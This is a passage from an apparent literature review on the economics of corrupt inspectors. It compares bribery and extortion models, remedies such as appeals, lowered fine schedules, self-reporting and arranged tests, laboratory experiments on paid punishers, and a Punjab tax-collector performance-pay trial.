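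They also suggest that extortion is less of a problem for people with good alternatives. A worker who could earn a decent living elsewhere will refuse a job that might leave her unpaid after working hard, so her employer has to pay her even when the inspector finds nothing conclusive. She then has less reason to bribe the inspector, and the employer can cut the inspector's reward for reporting "inconclusive" until he gains nothing by hiding proof. If her alternative is worth at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times the pay needed to compensate her for her effort, where *p* is the probability that the inspector learns the truth, the employer can pay a flat wage and withhold it only from proven shirkers. With an inspector who learns the truth 80 per cent of the time, her alternative need only be worth a quarter of that compensation, and extortion stops being a danger at an even lower value.

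Khalil and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why extortion is mainly a problem in poorer countries. The other is that those countries rely more on soft evidence. The argument about alternatives seems to apply mostly to employees, since a city that inspects restaurants does not pay their owners a wage. Reliance on soft evidence is the more convincing explanation for extortion by government inspectors.

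### Which is the lesser evil

Polinsky and Shavell reach a different conclusion for an inspector who bargains weakly and seldom has the chance to frame anyone. In their example, the best policy is to stop bribery with a high reward and tolerate extortion.

Khalil and colleagues attribute the difference partly to outside enforcement. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the government can hire people to look for bribery and framing, and can choose how hard they look and how heavily to fine the inspectors they catch. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that nobody can bribe these investigators. The employer in Khalil and colleagues' model has only the inspector. Khalil and colleagues also point to *θ*, the innocent person's risk as a fraction of the offender's. If inspectors can rarely frame anyone, extortion does little damage, and it makes sense to concentrate on bribery.

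The frequency of framing seems to matter more than the honest enforcers. We can check this by removing the enforcers from Polinsky and Shavell's model, so that nobody discovers a bribe or a frame. Assume that an inspector tells the truth when he gains nothing by lying. If the government pays no reward, he frames nobody, but he takes a bribe from every offender he catches. Deterrence is then *λpf*, where *λ* is his bargaining power, *p* the chance of catching an offender and *f* the fine. If the government pays him the whole fine as a reward, offenders can no longer bribe him, and they pay *f* when caught. But an innocent person in his power also loses *f*, so deterrence is (1 − *θ*)*pf*.

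In this simplified model, tolerating extortion is the better policy when 1 − *θ* is greater than *λ*. For the weak bargainer, 1 − *θ* is 0.9 and *λ* is 0.3, so tolerating extortion is far better even with no honest enforcers. For the strong bargainer, both values are 0.7, so the two policies are equally good.

When inspectors can frame innocent people nearly as often as they catch offenders, *θ* approaches one and 1 − *θ* approaches zero, so bribery becomes the lesser evil whenever the inspector has some bargaining power. This is close to Khalil and colleagues' model, where the inspector can hide proof of good work every time he finds it. The two papers therefore disagree more about how often inspectors have the opportunity to extort than about extortion itself.

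Polinsky and Shavell changed both the innocent person's risk and the inspector's bargaining power between their two examples, which makes it hard to see what caused the reversal. Either change would have been enough. In the strong bargainer's example, with outside checks unchanged, if only the innocent person's risk falls, from 30 to 10 per cent of the offender's, stopping bribery gives deterrence of about $1,096, compared with $935 for preventing framing. The two policies give equal deterrence when that risk is about 26 per cent of the offender's. If only the inspector's bargaining power falls, from 70 to 30 per cent, stopping bribery gives about $924 and preventing framing only about $582, because bribes are now so small.

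Honest enforcers can also spare the employer from having to choose which kind of corruption to prevent. Khalil and colleagues say that an honest appeals process with a large enough expected penalty would let the employer prevent both.

The ranking also depends on whether extortion changes anyone's behaviour. Khalil and colleagues describe Auriol's 2006 model of government procurement, which also has no outside enforcers. In that model, extortion only moves money from the firm to the official. Because stopping it is costly, a government may sometimes do better to allow it.

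### Threats that need no reward

An inspector who deals with the same people for years may carry out a threat at a loss so that the next victim will believe him. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2023), in *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion*, study what happens when people can commit to such threats. They do not model where the commitment comes from, but they have in mind a close-knit trade in which everyone hears how other people's deals turned out.

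In one model, a government buys something from a contractor and can hire an inspector who has partial information about her costs. The contractor knows her exact costs and what the inspector has learned. She and the inspector can secretly agree on what each will report and who will pay whom. The agreement also sets out what each will report if the other refuses to take part, which is how they make threats.

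The contractor can also threaten the inspector. Suppose the government asks both of them what the inspector found and fines him if their answers differ. Without extortion, this is a good way to get honest answers. But a contractor who can commit to a threat can demand part of the inspector's pay in return for not contradicting him, and a heavier fine makes him willing to give up more. Mookherjee and Tsumagari solve this by giving the inspector an extra reply that guarantees him a minimum payment whatever the contractor reports.

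They prove that, with this protection in place, anything the government can achieve while the two are making secret deals, it can also achieve with a contract that gives them no reason to make any. In their model, the government therefore never has to tolerate bribery to prevent extortion, or extortion to prevent bribery.

Their main result is that hiring the inspector is worthless to the government if the contractor has at least as much bargaining power as he does. The contractor already knows everything the inspector knows, so she can give him his guaranteed minimum, keep the rest and have him sign whichever report brings in the most money. Even if the inspector works for free, the government learns nothing it would not have learned from dealing with the contractor alone.

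If the inspector has more bargaining power, he is the one trying to take money, but he does not know the contractor's exact costs and has to guess how much she can afford to give up. This makes it harder for the inspector and contractor to cheat the government efficiently, and the government may benefit.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari give an example in which it does, adapted here to dollars. The government wants one item that is worth $100 to it, and the contractor's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Without an inspector, the government's best offer is $50, which the contractor accepts if her cost is lower. The government then hires an inspector, who is more likely to see signs of high costs when her costs are high. It offers slightly more than $50 when he reports high costs, so that it misses fewer worthwhile purchases.

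Because the government offers the contractor more when the inspector reports high costs, he can threaten to report low costs unless she pays him. The government therefore has to add a lump sum, which it pays her if he reports low costs. With the paper's example signal, the first dollar added to the high-cost offer gains the government about 25 cents from extra purchases and costs it about 17 cents in lump sums. Hiring the inspector is still worthwhile, but the lump sums cancel two thirds of the benefit. With other signals, they could cost more than the extra purchases gain. If the parties could collude but could not commit to threats, hiring an inspector in this setting would always be worthwhile.

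These results suggest that who chooses the inspector matters. A firm that picks its own auditor from many who want the job can insist on its terms, and it loses some of that power if the government assigns the auditor. Mookherjee and Tsumagari use this loss of bargaining power to explain why random assignment of pollution auditors worked in Gujarat. They point out that models without extortion cannot offer this explanation, because bargaining power makes no difference in them.

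Mookherjee and Tsumagari's explanation is not quite complete. They argue that assignment divides bargaining power more equally, but in their model an inspector is worthless unless he has more power than the other party. The model may also be too pessimistic about weak auditors, because it assumes that the firm sees everything the auditor has found. They could not establish their results for an auditor who keeps his findings to himself. They also say that an inspector adds nothing if the government puts him in charge of hiring and paying the contractor.

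Khalil and colleagues are more optimistic about weak inspectors. In their model, an inspector who learns the truth often enough is useful even if the worker has all the bargaining power. He can prove without her help that she shirked, he earns a reward for doing so, and she has no way to threaten him.

### Demanding money before knowing who is guilty

An officer can also demand money before finding out whether a person has done anything wrong, as the incompetent officers do in *Does it matter who extorts*. These officers extort money from law-abiding people and may also harass them, which in this model means investigating them without punishing them.

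A made-up example shows when an officer might choose harassment and when he might choose extortion. Suppose he stops drivers who may be carrying stolen goods, and he cannot tell by looking which ones are guilty. A guilty driver would pay up to $1,000 to avoid a search, and an innocent one would pay up to $100 to avoid the delay. If one driver in five is guilty, he earns most by demanding $1,000. The guilty pay, which earns him an average of $200 per driver, and he harasses the innocent by searching them when they refuse. If only one driver in twenty is guilty, demanding $1,000 earns him an average of $50, so he does better to extort $100 from everybody. In this example, extortion earns him more than harassment when more than nine in ten drivers are innocent.

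The officer in the example threatens only to carry out a search, which is part of his job, so he never needs to file a false report. Fines for framing will do little to stop this form of extortion, because the officer has not framed anyone.

The published version of *Does it matter who extorts* concludes that extortion by incompetent officers is a lesser evil than bribery, the opposite of Khalil and colleagues' ranking. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of official. Khalil and colleagues' inspector takes money from a worker after finding proof that she did her job, so he destroys information her employer could have used, whereas an incompetent officer has no such information to destroy. This distinction may be hard to use in practice, since an officer who knows that a driver is innocent can pretend to be incompetent.

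### The influence of colleagues

All these inspectors care only about money. *Controlling Extortion and Collusion* (Banerjee, Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2025) adds a moral standard that depends on how many officers in the bureaucracy are corrupt. Some officers are more sensitive to it than others. The number of corrupt officers depends on the penalty for collusion and the chance of conviction. A penalty can therefore affect officers both by making bribes riskier and by changing what their colleagues regard as normal.

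In this model, extortion occurs only when penalties are low and complying with the rules is cheap. Cheap compliance may matter because it leaves officers more innocent firms to threaten. Higher penalties, active independent auditors such as the media, and courts that judge extortion cases more accurately all limit extortion.

The finding about courts seems to conflict with Polinsky and Shavell's advice not to pursue inspectors for extortion, in case they frame their victims instead. An officer with a conscience, or one whose colleagues are mostly honest, might neither extort nor frame. Banerjee and colleagues also find that limiting regulated firms' profits encourages compliance and reduces both collusion and extortion, though it reduces collusion more.

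## Models of appeals, lower fines and other remedies

In most of the models described so far, the government controls inspectors only through their pay and the penalties for corruption. Several economists have tried to avoid the trade-off between bribery and extortion by giving the government other tools, such as a court of appeal, a different schedule of fines or reports from the inspected firms. Each of these remedies requires the government to find out something for itself.

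### How much an inspector can overcharge

Mishra and Mookherjee let firms appeal. Suppose an inspector threatens to exaggerate a factory's pollution, which would raise its fine by an amount *S*. An appeal costs *L*. With probability *x*, the court discovers the truth, cancels the excess fine and refunds the cost of the appeal. Otherwise the factory loses both *S* and *L*. Appealing therefore costs it (1 − *x*)(*S* + *L*) on average, while accepting the false report costs it *S*. It appeals if the first amount is smaller, which means that

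*S* > *L*(1 − *x*)/*x*.

The inspector can work this out too, so he overcharges by no more than *L*(1 − *x*)/*x*, where *L* is the cost of an appeal and *x* is the probability that it succeeds. If an appeal costs $10,000 and succeeds one time in five, he can overcharge by up to $40,000. If it succeeds four times in five, the limit is $2,500. Halving the cost of an appeal also halves the limit, so a government can protect firms by making appeals cheaper as well as by making courts more accurate.

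The factory will usually pay the inspector to report the truth instead. If he earns a commission of *r* on each dollar of fines, he would make *rS* from the false report, and the factory would lose *S*. If they agree on the midpoint between these amounts, the factory pays him (1 + *r*)*S*/2. When the limit is $40,000, it pays $40,000 if he keeps the whole fine and $30,000 if he keeps half.

In this model, inspectors always stop just short of provoking an appeal, so the court never hears a case. The absence of appeals is therefore not evidence that inspectors are honest.

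The limit holds only if the inspector fears an appeal. Otherwise he could report an enormous violation and risk losing in court. Mishra and Mookherjee assume that the court punishes him heavily enough to prevent this. If he keeps the whole fine, a penalty larger than (1 − *x*)/*x* times everything the factory owns is enough, where *x* is the probability that an appeal succeeds. For a factory worth $100,000, that is $25,000 when appeals succeed four times in five, and $400,000 when they succeed one time in five.

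Mishra and Mookherjee say that their approach can work even with very weak courts. But the less often a court discovers the truth, the more it has to fine the inspectors it catches, and few inspectors could pay a fine of $400,000.

### Lower fines

The limit on overcharging does not depend on how much the factory has polluted. Overcharging every factory by $40,000 would therefore leave deterrence unchanged, like the lump-sum tax in Motta's model. This does not hold for the highest fines, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

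The table gives a made-up example. Each firm owns $100,000, the limit on overcharging is $40,000, and the inspector keeps the whole fine.

| Pollution | Fine with honest inspectors | Fine plus bribe with extortion | Lowered fine | Lowered fine plus bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $20,000 | $60,000 | −$20,000 | $20,000 |
| Moderate | $60,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Heavy | $90,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
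| Extreme | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

With extortion and the original fines, a moderate polluter already loses everything it owns, so it has no reason to avoid extreme pollution. Mishra and Mookherjee propose lowering the fine by $40,000 for every level of pollution the government is willing to tolerate and keeping the highest fines for anything worse. Inspectors can then overcharge all these firms by the same amount. Extortion continues, but each firm pays the same total as it would have with honest inspectors.

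The light polluter's fine is now negative. The government pays it a subsidy of $20,000, and it hands the inspector $40,000.

The government collects $40,000 less from each firm. It can recover the money by cutting the inspector's salary, since he receives $40,000 in bribes. If he keeps only half of each fine, the bribe is $30,000, and Mishra and Mookherjee calculate that the government loses the other $10,000. In this example, however, it could avoid that loss if it lowered fines by only $30,000. The heavy polluter's fine would then be $60,000, which still leaves room for a $40,000 overcharge.

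The same approach can work where commissions are too small to prevent bribery, although the fines must be set differently. In this version of the model, inspectors report every firm as clean in return for a bribe. Suppose an inspector earns no commission, journalists expose 10 per cent of bribes, and each side then pays a penalty of twice the evaded fine. Adding a dollar to the fine for heavier pollution costs the polluter only about 70 cents. The government must therefore widen the differences between fines by about 43 per cent, and lower the whole schedule to keep it within what firms can pay. Inspectors would record no pollution at all, and the fines would work mainly by determining the size of the bribes.

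Deterrence also survives if some inspectors are honest, because the amount a firm saves by meeting an honest inspector instead of a corrupt one is the same however much it pollutes. If a government cuts salaries to recover the bribes, it may attract only corrupt inspectors. Mishra and Mookherjee say this does not reduce welfare in their model, which treats a bribe as a transfer. A real government might reasonably object to setting salaries so low that only corrupt inspectors would accept them.

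Firms may also differ in how much an appeal costs them. The remedy still works if those costs are unrelated to how much a firm wants to pollute. Mishra and Mookherjee see no compelling reason to expect a connection, but large factories may well both pollute more and employ better lawyers. Inspectors could then extort less from heavy polluters than from light ones, which would weaken deterrence.

The main difficulty is money. If the expected bribes exceed an inspector's salary, he has to pay for his job, as in tax farming, and many inspectors could not afford to. Some countries also have minimum salary rules. If the government cannot cut salaries, lowering the fines costs it about $40,000 per inspected firm in the example. A government short of money may have to give up deterring light pollution and raise the amount it allows. Mishra and Mookherjee suspect this shortage is the main reason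 corruption is so hard to control.

When extortion is the only problem, this remedy can work without the government detecting any bribes or threats. But its courts have to discover some false reports and punish the inspectors responsible. The government also has to know roughly what appeals cost and how often they succeed to determine how far to lower the fines.

### Appeals that cost innocent people money

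The simpler remedy of asking the firm as well as the inspector what happened is not enough, as Mishra (2005) explains in *Optimal enforcement policies under the threat of collusion and extortion*. To stop extortion, the authority has to let a clean firm gain by contradicting an inspector who falsely reports pollution, but a polluter would then gain by contradicting an honest inspector. The authority receives the same two conflicting reports in both cases, so it needs a way to check who is right.

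In Mishra's model, the court sometimes rules against a clean firm and sometimes lets a polluting firm win. If the government can freely choose the compensation for winning an appeal and the inspector's penalty for losing one, a court that is right more than half the time is enough to prevent both bribery and extortion. Clean firms are more likely to win than polluters, so there is always a level of compensation that makes an appeal worthwhile only for clean firms.

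In this design, the inspector pays a penalty at least as large as the compensation. A 2011 law in the Indian state of Karnataka works similarly. According to Loughborough University's *Rewarding public officials for successful enforcement could cut low-level corruption*, it allows citizens to appeal against late or poor public services, and the responsible official has to compensate those who win.

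Governments often cannot choose compensation freely. The next table applies Mishra's conditions to cases where a winning firm gets back only some of its costs, assuming that an appeal costs $10,000 and the court is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Share of costs refunded to winners | Smallest false fine worth appealing | Largest fine a guilty firm won't appeal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,500 | $50,000 |
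| Half | $7,500 | $45,000 |
| All | $2,500 | $40,000 |

If the refund is small, an inspector can safely extort money by threatening a false fine that is too small to be worth fighting. A bigger refund protects innocent people from smaller false fines, but it also tempts more guilty people to appeal against large fines.

Mishra found that this can change which activities a government should forbid. In one of his examples, with amounts converted here to thousands of dollars, a firm can pay at most $40,000, and an appeal always reveals the truth but costs a net $24,000. To protect both clean firms and moderate polluters from exaggerated reports, the fine for moderate pollution would have to be more than $24,000, and the fine for heavy pollution more than $24,000 above that. The fine for heavy pollution would then exceed $48,000, which no firm can pay. Mishra shows that leaving some firms unprotected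 would not achieve the ideal pattern of pollution either.

The government can instead fine every polluter $40,000. A clean firm will appeal against a false fine of that size, and an inspector cannot threaten a moderate polluter with a larger one. The disadvantage is that the fine deters one firm in the example from moderate pollution that would gain it $16,000 and do only $15,000 of harm. Mishra calls this over-enforcement, and it is the best policy here if inspections are cheap enough. In other cases the government does better to legalise the smaller offence and concentrate on the larger one.

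### Letting firms report themselves

*Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* (Angelucci and Russo 2017; final version in the *International Economic Review*, 2022) proposes a way to prevent both kinds of corruption without a court of appeal. It studies officials who check whether a firm has met some requirement before the firm receives a permit.

Suppose a permit is worth $10,000 to a firm, and an official who makes the wrong decision faces an expected penalty of $1,000. He can charge a firm that has broken the rules $10,000 for the permit, which leaves him $9,000 after the expected penalty. To stop him with rewards alone, the government would have to pay him at least $9,000 more for refusing a permit than for granting one, but any difference above $1,000 would make extortion profitable.

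In Angelucci and Russo's scheme, the firm can report its own non-compliance to the government after it and the official learn the inspection result, but before the official decides on the permit. If the firm reports itself, the government refuses the permit and pays the official a $9,000 bonus. If the firm says nothing, the official decides on the permit and earns the same either way.

A firm that has obeyed the rules says nothing. The official would then earn no bonus by refusing the permit and would risk the penalty, so he grants it. His threat to refuse is not credible, and the firm does not need to pay him.

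A firm that has broken the rules knows that the official will refuse the permit unless it bribes him, so it loses nothing by reporting itself. The official expects it to do so, and his bonus is worth as much to him as the largest bribe the firm would pay. The government can give firms a small reward for reporting themselves, such as a refund of the application fee. If the reward is $200, a firm will offer at most $9,800 for the permit, and the government can lower the bonus to $8,800.

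The bonus no longer encourages false accusations because the official cannot earn it without the firm's cooperation. The government does not have to check whether firms' reports are true. It still needs some chance of catching officials who make the wrong decision, because an official who faced no penalty would have no financial reason to give a silent firm its permit.

The timing of a firm's report matters a great deal. If a guilty firm could promise in advance not to report itself, the official would expect no bonus and would take a bribe instead. Angelucci and Russo suggest letting firms report themselves only some time after their meeting with the official. If the official could commit to refusing the permit before the firm reported, an innocent firm might as well report itself and collect the small reward.

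An official could also pay friends to submit bogus applications and then report themselves. Angelucci and Russo suggest assigning applications at random and capping the number each official handles. Application costs and fines for non-compliance would make this fraud more expensive too.

The scheme also has to be worth the cost of the bonuses. If it costs society $1.30 to raise and pay out each dollar, refusing a permit to a firm that has broken the rules has to prevent more than $11,700 of harm. If the harm is very large, the government should ban the activity, because officials fail to detect some offenders.

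According to Loughborough University, Russo gives the example of a police officer who earns a bonus when a driver pays a speeding ticket early. Angelucci and Russo mention similar contracts in Britain, where some local authorities hire private companies to enforce parking rules and pay them bonuses for uncontested tickets. Drivers who settle early often get a discount.

These examples are more open to abuse than the permit scheme, because the officer issues the ticket before the driver admits anything. Suppose a driver can settle a $100 ticket for $50. An innocent driver who would have to spend more than $50 worth of time contesting it may pay, and the officer then earns a bonus for a false ticket. The bonus discourages officers from ticketing people who will contest the ticket, but it does little to protect people who don't have the time or money to do so.

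### Arranged violations

An authority can also test whether an inspector is telling the truth by secretly arranging what he will find. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, used this idea to design a contract for a monitor whose work nobody else can observe. His main concern was laziness, but the contract also punishes false reports.

In the working paper version, Rahman (2010) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to check the till against the bills each night. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look. So she sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

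This example uses made-up figures based on Rahman's payment formula. Suppose Ann takes money one night in five, and Bob would need $10 to make counting the till worth his trouble. She pays him $50 for correctly reporting a mismatch and $12.50 for correctly reporting none. If he gives the same answer every night without counting, he earns an average of $10. If he counts, he earns an average of $20, which leaves him with the same $10 after subtracting $10 for his trouble. Slightly higher payments make counting the better choice.

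If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay $1,000 for a correctly reported mismatch. Rare tests therefore require very large payments, and Rahman acknowledges that real employers may not be able to make them.

This is harder for a health department, because it does not control most kitchens and knows the truth only about those it has arranged. It can plant a violation in a kitchen to catch an inspector who takes bribes or doesn't look. To catch one who invents violations, it needs kitchens it knows are clean. If the owners work for the department, they can report any demand for money.

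Many of the real tests that Rahman describes look for missed violations. The US airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on screeners' monitors and has people try to smuggle in weapons. Other tests look for corruption. Police departments have set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would seek payments for protection. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, people who judge the quality of images occasionally receive images of known quality. If these include good images as well as bad ones, they can also expose workers who report faults that aren't there.

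The authority has to know the true state of the arranged cases, keep it secret from the inspector and be able to prove it afterwards. The last requirement protects the inspector, because an authority that didn't have to prove the true state might lie about it to avoid paying him.

Such tests are vulnerable because they depend on secrecy. In another of Rahman's examples, an employer occasionally tells a worker to shirk and pays a monitor for noticing. If the worker tells the monitor about the instructions, neither of them needs to make any effort. Rahman designed payments that remove the worker's incentive to tell, but they cannot stop the monitor from buying the information. The employer also loses the work that the worker would have done. Rahman suggests avoiding this loss by asking the worker to do something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks, and paying the monitor for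 reporting it.

### Penalties for false whistleblower reports

A government can depend less on inspectors if it pays employees to report their company's crimes, but employees may then make false accusations for the reward. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) concluded in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud* that the government has to choose the rewards, the penalties for fraudulent reports and the courts' standard of proof together. Whistleblowers who face severe retaliation need larger rewards, which call for tougher penalties for lying.

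Suppose, for example, that an honest employee expects to lose $300,000 in future earnings by reporting her employer, and courts uphold 60 per cent of true reports, so she needs a reward of at least $500,000. A dishonest colleague who is about to lose his job anyway has no future earnings at stake. If courts uphold 10 per cent of false reports, the same reward means that inventing a crime earns him $50,000 on average. If prosecutors can prove the lie in one in five of the false reports that fail, the penalty for lying has to be over $277,000 to deter him.

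If courts uphold 30 per cent of false reports, an employee who lies can expect to gain $150,000, and the penalty has to exceed $1 million to deter him. Few employees could pay that. Unreliable courts might also punish honest employees whose reports fail, which would discourage them from coming forward. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that whistleblower reward programmes are not viable where courts are imprecise, whistleblowers are poorly protected or penalties for false reports are mild.

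The authority has to verify whether the company committed the crime and, if the court rejects the accusation, whether the employee lied. The second is often harder to verify, because an employee can be honestly mistaken about what her employer did.

Fraudulent reporting does not appear to have been a major problem in the United States, according to a FREE Policy Brief that reports only a few anecdotal cases. This gives some reassurance about the reports that courts and agencies have examined closely. But a false report that a court believes is counted as true, and the authorities may never hear about a company that pays an employee not to make a false report.

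## Laboratory and field experiments

Official files rarely show which reports were false. Experimenters can tell more easily, because in a laboratory they know who broke the rules, and in the field they can send their own surveyors to check what the inspector reported. Most laboratory experiments test whether people will punish the innocent for money and how others react. The field trials test what happens when a government changes how it pays its inspectors.

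### Punishing the innocent for money

Xiao and Tan, in *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, used a game in which one player sends another a message that may be a lie. A third player sees whether it is a lie and can punish the sender. When the third players could profit from punishing, most punished the sender whether or not the sender had lied. When they had to explain their decisions, significantly more of them punished only liars, and senders behaved more honestly.

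The third players did not have to deceive anyone, because no authority had to believe them. Framing someone in real life usually takes a convincing lie, so the game probably makes it look easier than it is.

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, measured the effect of rewarding people for punishing others. In one experiment, 668 people in the United States played twelve rounds of an online game. In each round, one player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. In the last eight rounds, a third player could take $5 or $10 away from the first. In four of those rounds, the third player earned five cents for doing so.

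| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Punished a player who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Punished a player who shared equally | 8% | 23% |

The five-cent reward made people more willing to punish selfish players, but it also nearly tripled how often they punished fair ones. In the economists' models, deterrence depends on the difference between these two punishment rates. That difference grew from 43 to 49 percentage points, so by this measure the reward slightly strengthened deterrence.

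Rewards can also make people punish less. *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* (Rai, 2022) reported four experiments with 1,495 American participants. In a game with real money, offering a bonus for punishing unfair players nearly halved people's willingness to do it, though large enough payments restored it. Participants also thought worse of punishers who accepted money. It is unclear why the results of the two sets of experiments differ. The size of the bonus can't fully explain the difference, since five cents increased punishment in the later set.

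Some people also abuse the power to punish when nobody pays them for using it. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) put people in groups of four for thirty rounds and let each member contribute up to 20 tokens to a common account that benefited everyone. One member, chosen at random, could punish the others at no cost. More than 80 per cent of these punishers at least once punished someone who had contributed more than they had.

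Hoeft and Mill's measure covers more than framing. It also includes hypocrisy, as when a punisher who contributed five tokens punishes someone who contributed twelve and kept eight. Punishers could gain from punishing others, because they received a share of whatever people contributed out of fear. Punishers with greater power abused it more as the game went on. Showing everyone what each member had contributed substantially reduced abuse by these powerful punishers, but had little effect on those with limited power.

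### How people respond to paid punishers

Alam and Rai's players shared much less often when the punishers were paid, although by the models' measure they should have shared slightly more often. With paid punishers, a player who kept everything lost an average of $4.90 more in penalties than one who shared, if the rates in the table held for a $10 penalty. With unpaid punishers, the difference was $4.30. Sharing dropped in the first round with paid punishers, before they had punished anybody, and did not recover.

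The same thing happened in a simpler experiment with 950 people who each made one decision. About 58 per cent shared when there was no punisher, 59 per cent when there was an unpaid one and 49 per cent when there was a paid one.

One explanation is that people pay attention to why someone is punishing them. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, found that when people know an enforcer can profit from punishing, they no longer take punishment as a sign that somebody broke a rule, and it influences their behavior much less. In the models, by contrast, a fine affects people only through the money they expect to lose.

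Another explanation is that the players expected paid punishers to be more unfair than they actually were. If so, they should have learned otherwise from experience. Alam and Rai tested this with 994 people who played eight rounds against a punisher they believed was human but was actually a program that punished every selfish decision and no fair ones. Sharing gradually increased whether or not the players thought the punisher was paid, but the gap between the two groups did not close.

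Alam and Rai told some of their 1,011 participants, before they decided whether to share, that the punisher could take money only from players who had kept everything. This rule increased sharing overall, and the increase was larger when the punisher was paid. The rule works somewhat like hard evidence in the models, because the punisher can ignore an offence but cannot invent one. This suggests that a government has more to gain from making evidence difficult to forge if it pays its inspectors by results. Alam and Rai acknowledge that they could not tell how much of the effect came from removing the fear of unfair punishment and how much from signalling that players were supposed to share.

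People do not seem to foresee this. Alam and Rai let 399 people who stood to receive a share choose what kind of punisher, if any, would watch the player with the money. The most popular choice, at 42.5 per cent, was a paid punisher, even though it was worth $4.87 on average, compared with $5.84 for no punisher. If voters reason in the same way, bounties for inspectors could be popular even where they make things worse.

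A punisher's motive can matter even when the punishment is the same. *Norm-Signalling Punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) reports an online experiment with 883 people in Britain. One player chose between a project that paid all three players £8 and one that paid two of them, including the chooser, £12 and the third £6. Beforehand, another player could attach a £2 fee to the second project, which still paid the chooser more than the first. In some groups, the player who stood to get £6 decided whether to add the fee, and in others a bystander did.

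In an experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, some people chose the fair project when there was no fee and the selfish one when there was a fee. This happened more often when the person who set the fee would benefit from the fair project. A fee set by such a person also made the selfish choice seem less shameful. The person did not keep the fee, so the experiment did not directly test commissions, but an inspector who keeps part of every fine has a more obvious selfish motive than the person who set the fee.

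All these experiments are games played for small sums, and Alam and Rai recruited only Americans. A restaurant owner facing a $10,000 fine may care more about the fine than about the inspector's motives. The games also leave out extortion, because the punisher cannot ask for money in return for not punishing someone.

### Extortion in the laboratory

Experimenters who study demands that innocent people pay bribes often call them harassment bribery, and call bribery by the guilty collusive bribery. In an experiment by Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023), the type of bribery that can arise depends on whether the punishment rules protect people who cooperate.

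In the experiments reported in *Corrupt police*, citizens decided whether to obey the law or break it at other people's expense. Officers saw what each citizen did and could fine law-breakers, and could also extort bribes from anyone. They used bribes mainly in place of fines, to punish law-breakers, and crime was substantially lower than in a version without police.

In terms of Polinsky and Shavell's model, corrupt policing still deterred crime in this experiment because innocent people ran a much smaller risk than offenders. This result is more favourable than Xiao and Tan's, where most of those who could profit punished honest and dishonest people alike. The officers in *Corrupt police* may have cared who deserved to pay. Real officers often do not know who is guilty, so they would find it harder to be so selective.

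*Letting the briber go free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) studied bribes that officials demand for services to which citizens are already entitled. It tested a proposal to punish only the official and give legal immunity to the citizen who pays, so that she can safely report him. The participants were students from three universities in Hyderabad. According to a co-author's summary in the Indian School of Business magazine ISBInsight, 25 per cent of citizens reported demands for bribes when both sides were liable and 59 per cent when only the official was. The share of officials who asked for a bribe fell from 38 to 24 per cent.

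Officials asked for fewer bribes when citizens had immunity for reporting them, so encouraging victims to report can evidently do some good. But the policy worked less well when officials could retaliate or when citizens had little to gain from reporting, and Abbink and colleagues concluded that immunity alone might not be enough outside the laboratory. Their result on retaliation gives some support to Polinsky and Shavell's warning about punishing extortion, since an inspector can retaliate by framing someone who won't pay.

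Some critics of whistleblower laws worry that unproductive employees will make false accusations to protect their jobs. *Whistleblower protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which employees could accuse their employer of fraud. When protection was easy to obtain, employees made more reports, both true and false. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Requiring firmer evidence before granting protection reduced the problem.

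In most of the inspector models, false reports do harm because the authority believes them. In this experiment, they also did harm by making the authority take true reports less seriously.

### Tax collectors on commission in Punjab

The largest test of rewards for inspectors took place in Punjab, Pakistan, where Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015), in *Tax Farming Redux*, worked with the provincial government for two years on its urban property tax. The province has 482 tax units, called circles, each with a few thousand properties and a team of an inspector, a clerk and a constable. The government held public lotteries to choose 218 circles for performance pay.

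The tax on a property depends on its size, location and use. Owners owe ten times as much on a rented home as on one they live in, and three to six times as much on a commercial building as on a residential one. The inspector decides how to classify each property, and almost nobody checks. He can therefore save an owner a lot of money by listing a rented house as owner-occupied. In principle, he could also threaten to list an owner-occupied house as rented.

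Khan and colleagues compared three ways of paying the teams. The first gave them a share of the revenue they collected above a benchmark based on earlier years. This share was 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the size of the circle, and averaged 30 per cent. The second used the same formula but adjusted the pay for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of the assessments. In the third, a committee of senior officials awarded bonuses using a wider set of criteria. Many of the staff at least doubled their salaries.

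By the second year, revenue in the circles with performance pay was 9.4 log points (about 10 per cent) higher than in the others. Over the two years, revenue there grew by 41 per cent, compared with 28 per cent elsewhere. The scheme that paid only for revenue raised it the most, by 12.9 log points. Taxpayers were on average no less satisfied with the tax office.

To find out about bribes, surveyors visited about 12,000 randomly chosen properties. In a pilot, few people had been willing to say whether they paid bribes themselves, so the surveyors asked how much the owner of a similar property would typically pay in a year. The answer was 594 rupees (about $6) higher in the circles with performance pay, an increase of about a third. People there also said such payments were more frequent.

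Most owners in these circles saw no change in their tax. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that inspectors added to the register or reassessed. The owners of these properties paid much more tax but, unlike their neighbours, did not report higher bribes. Among the newly registered properties, 53 per cent existed before the experiment began. Khan and colleagues think the inspectors had probably known about many of them and began to report them when it became profitable.

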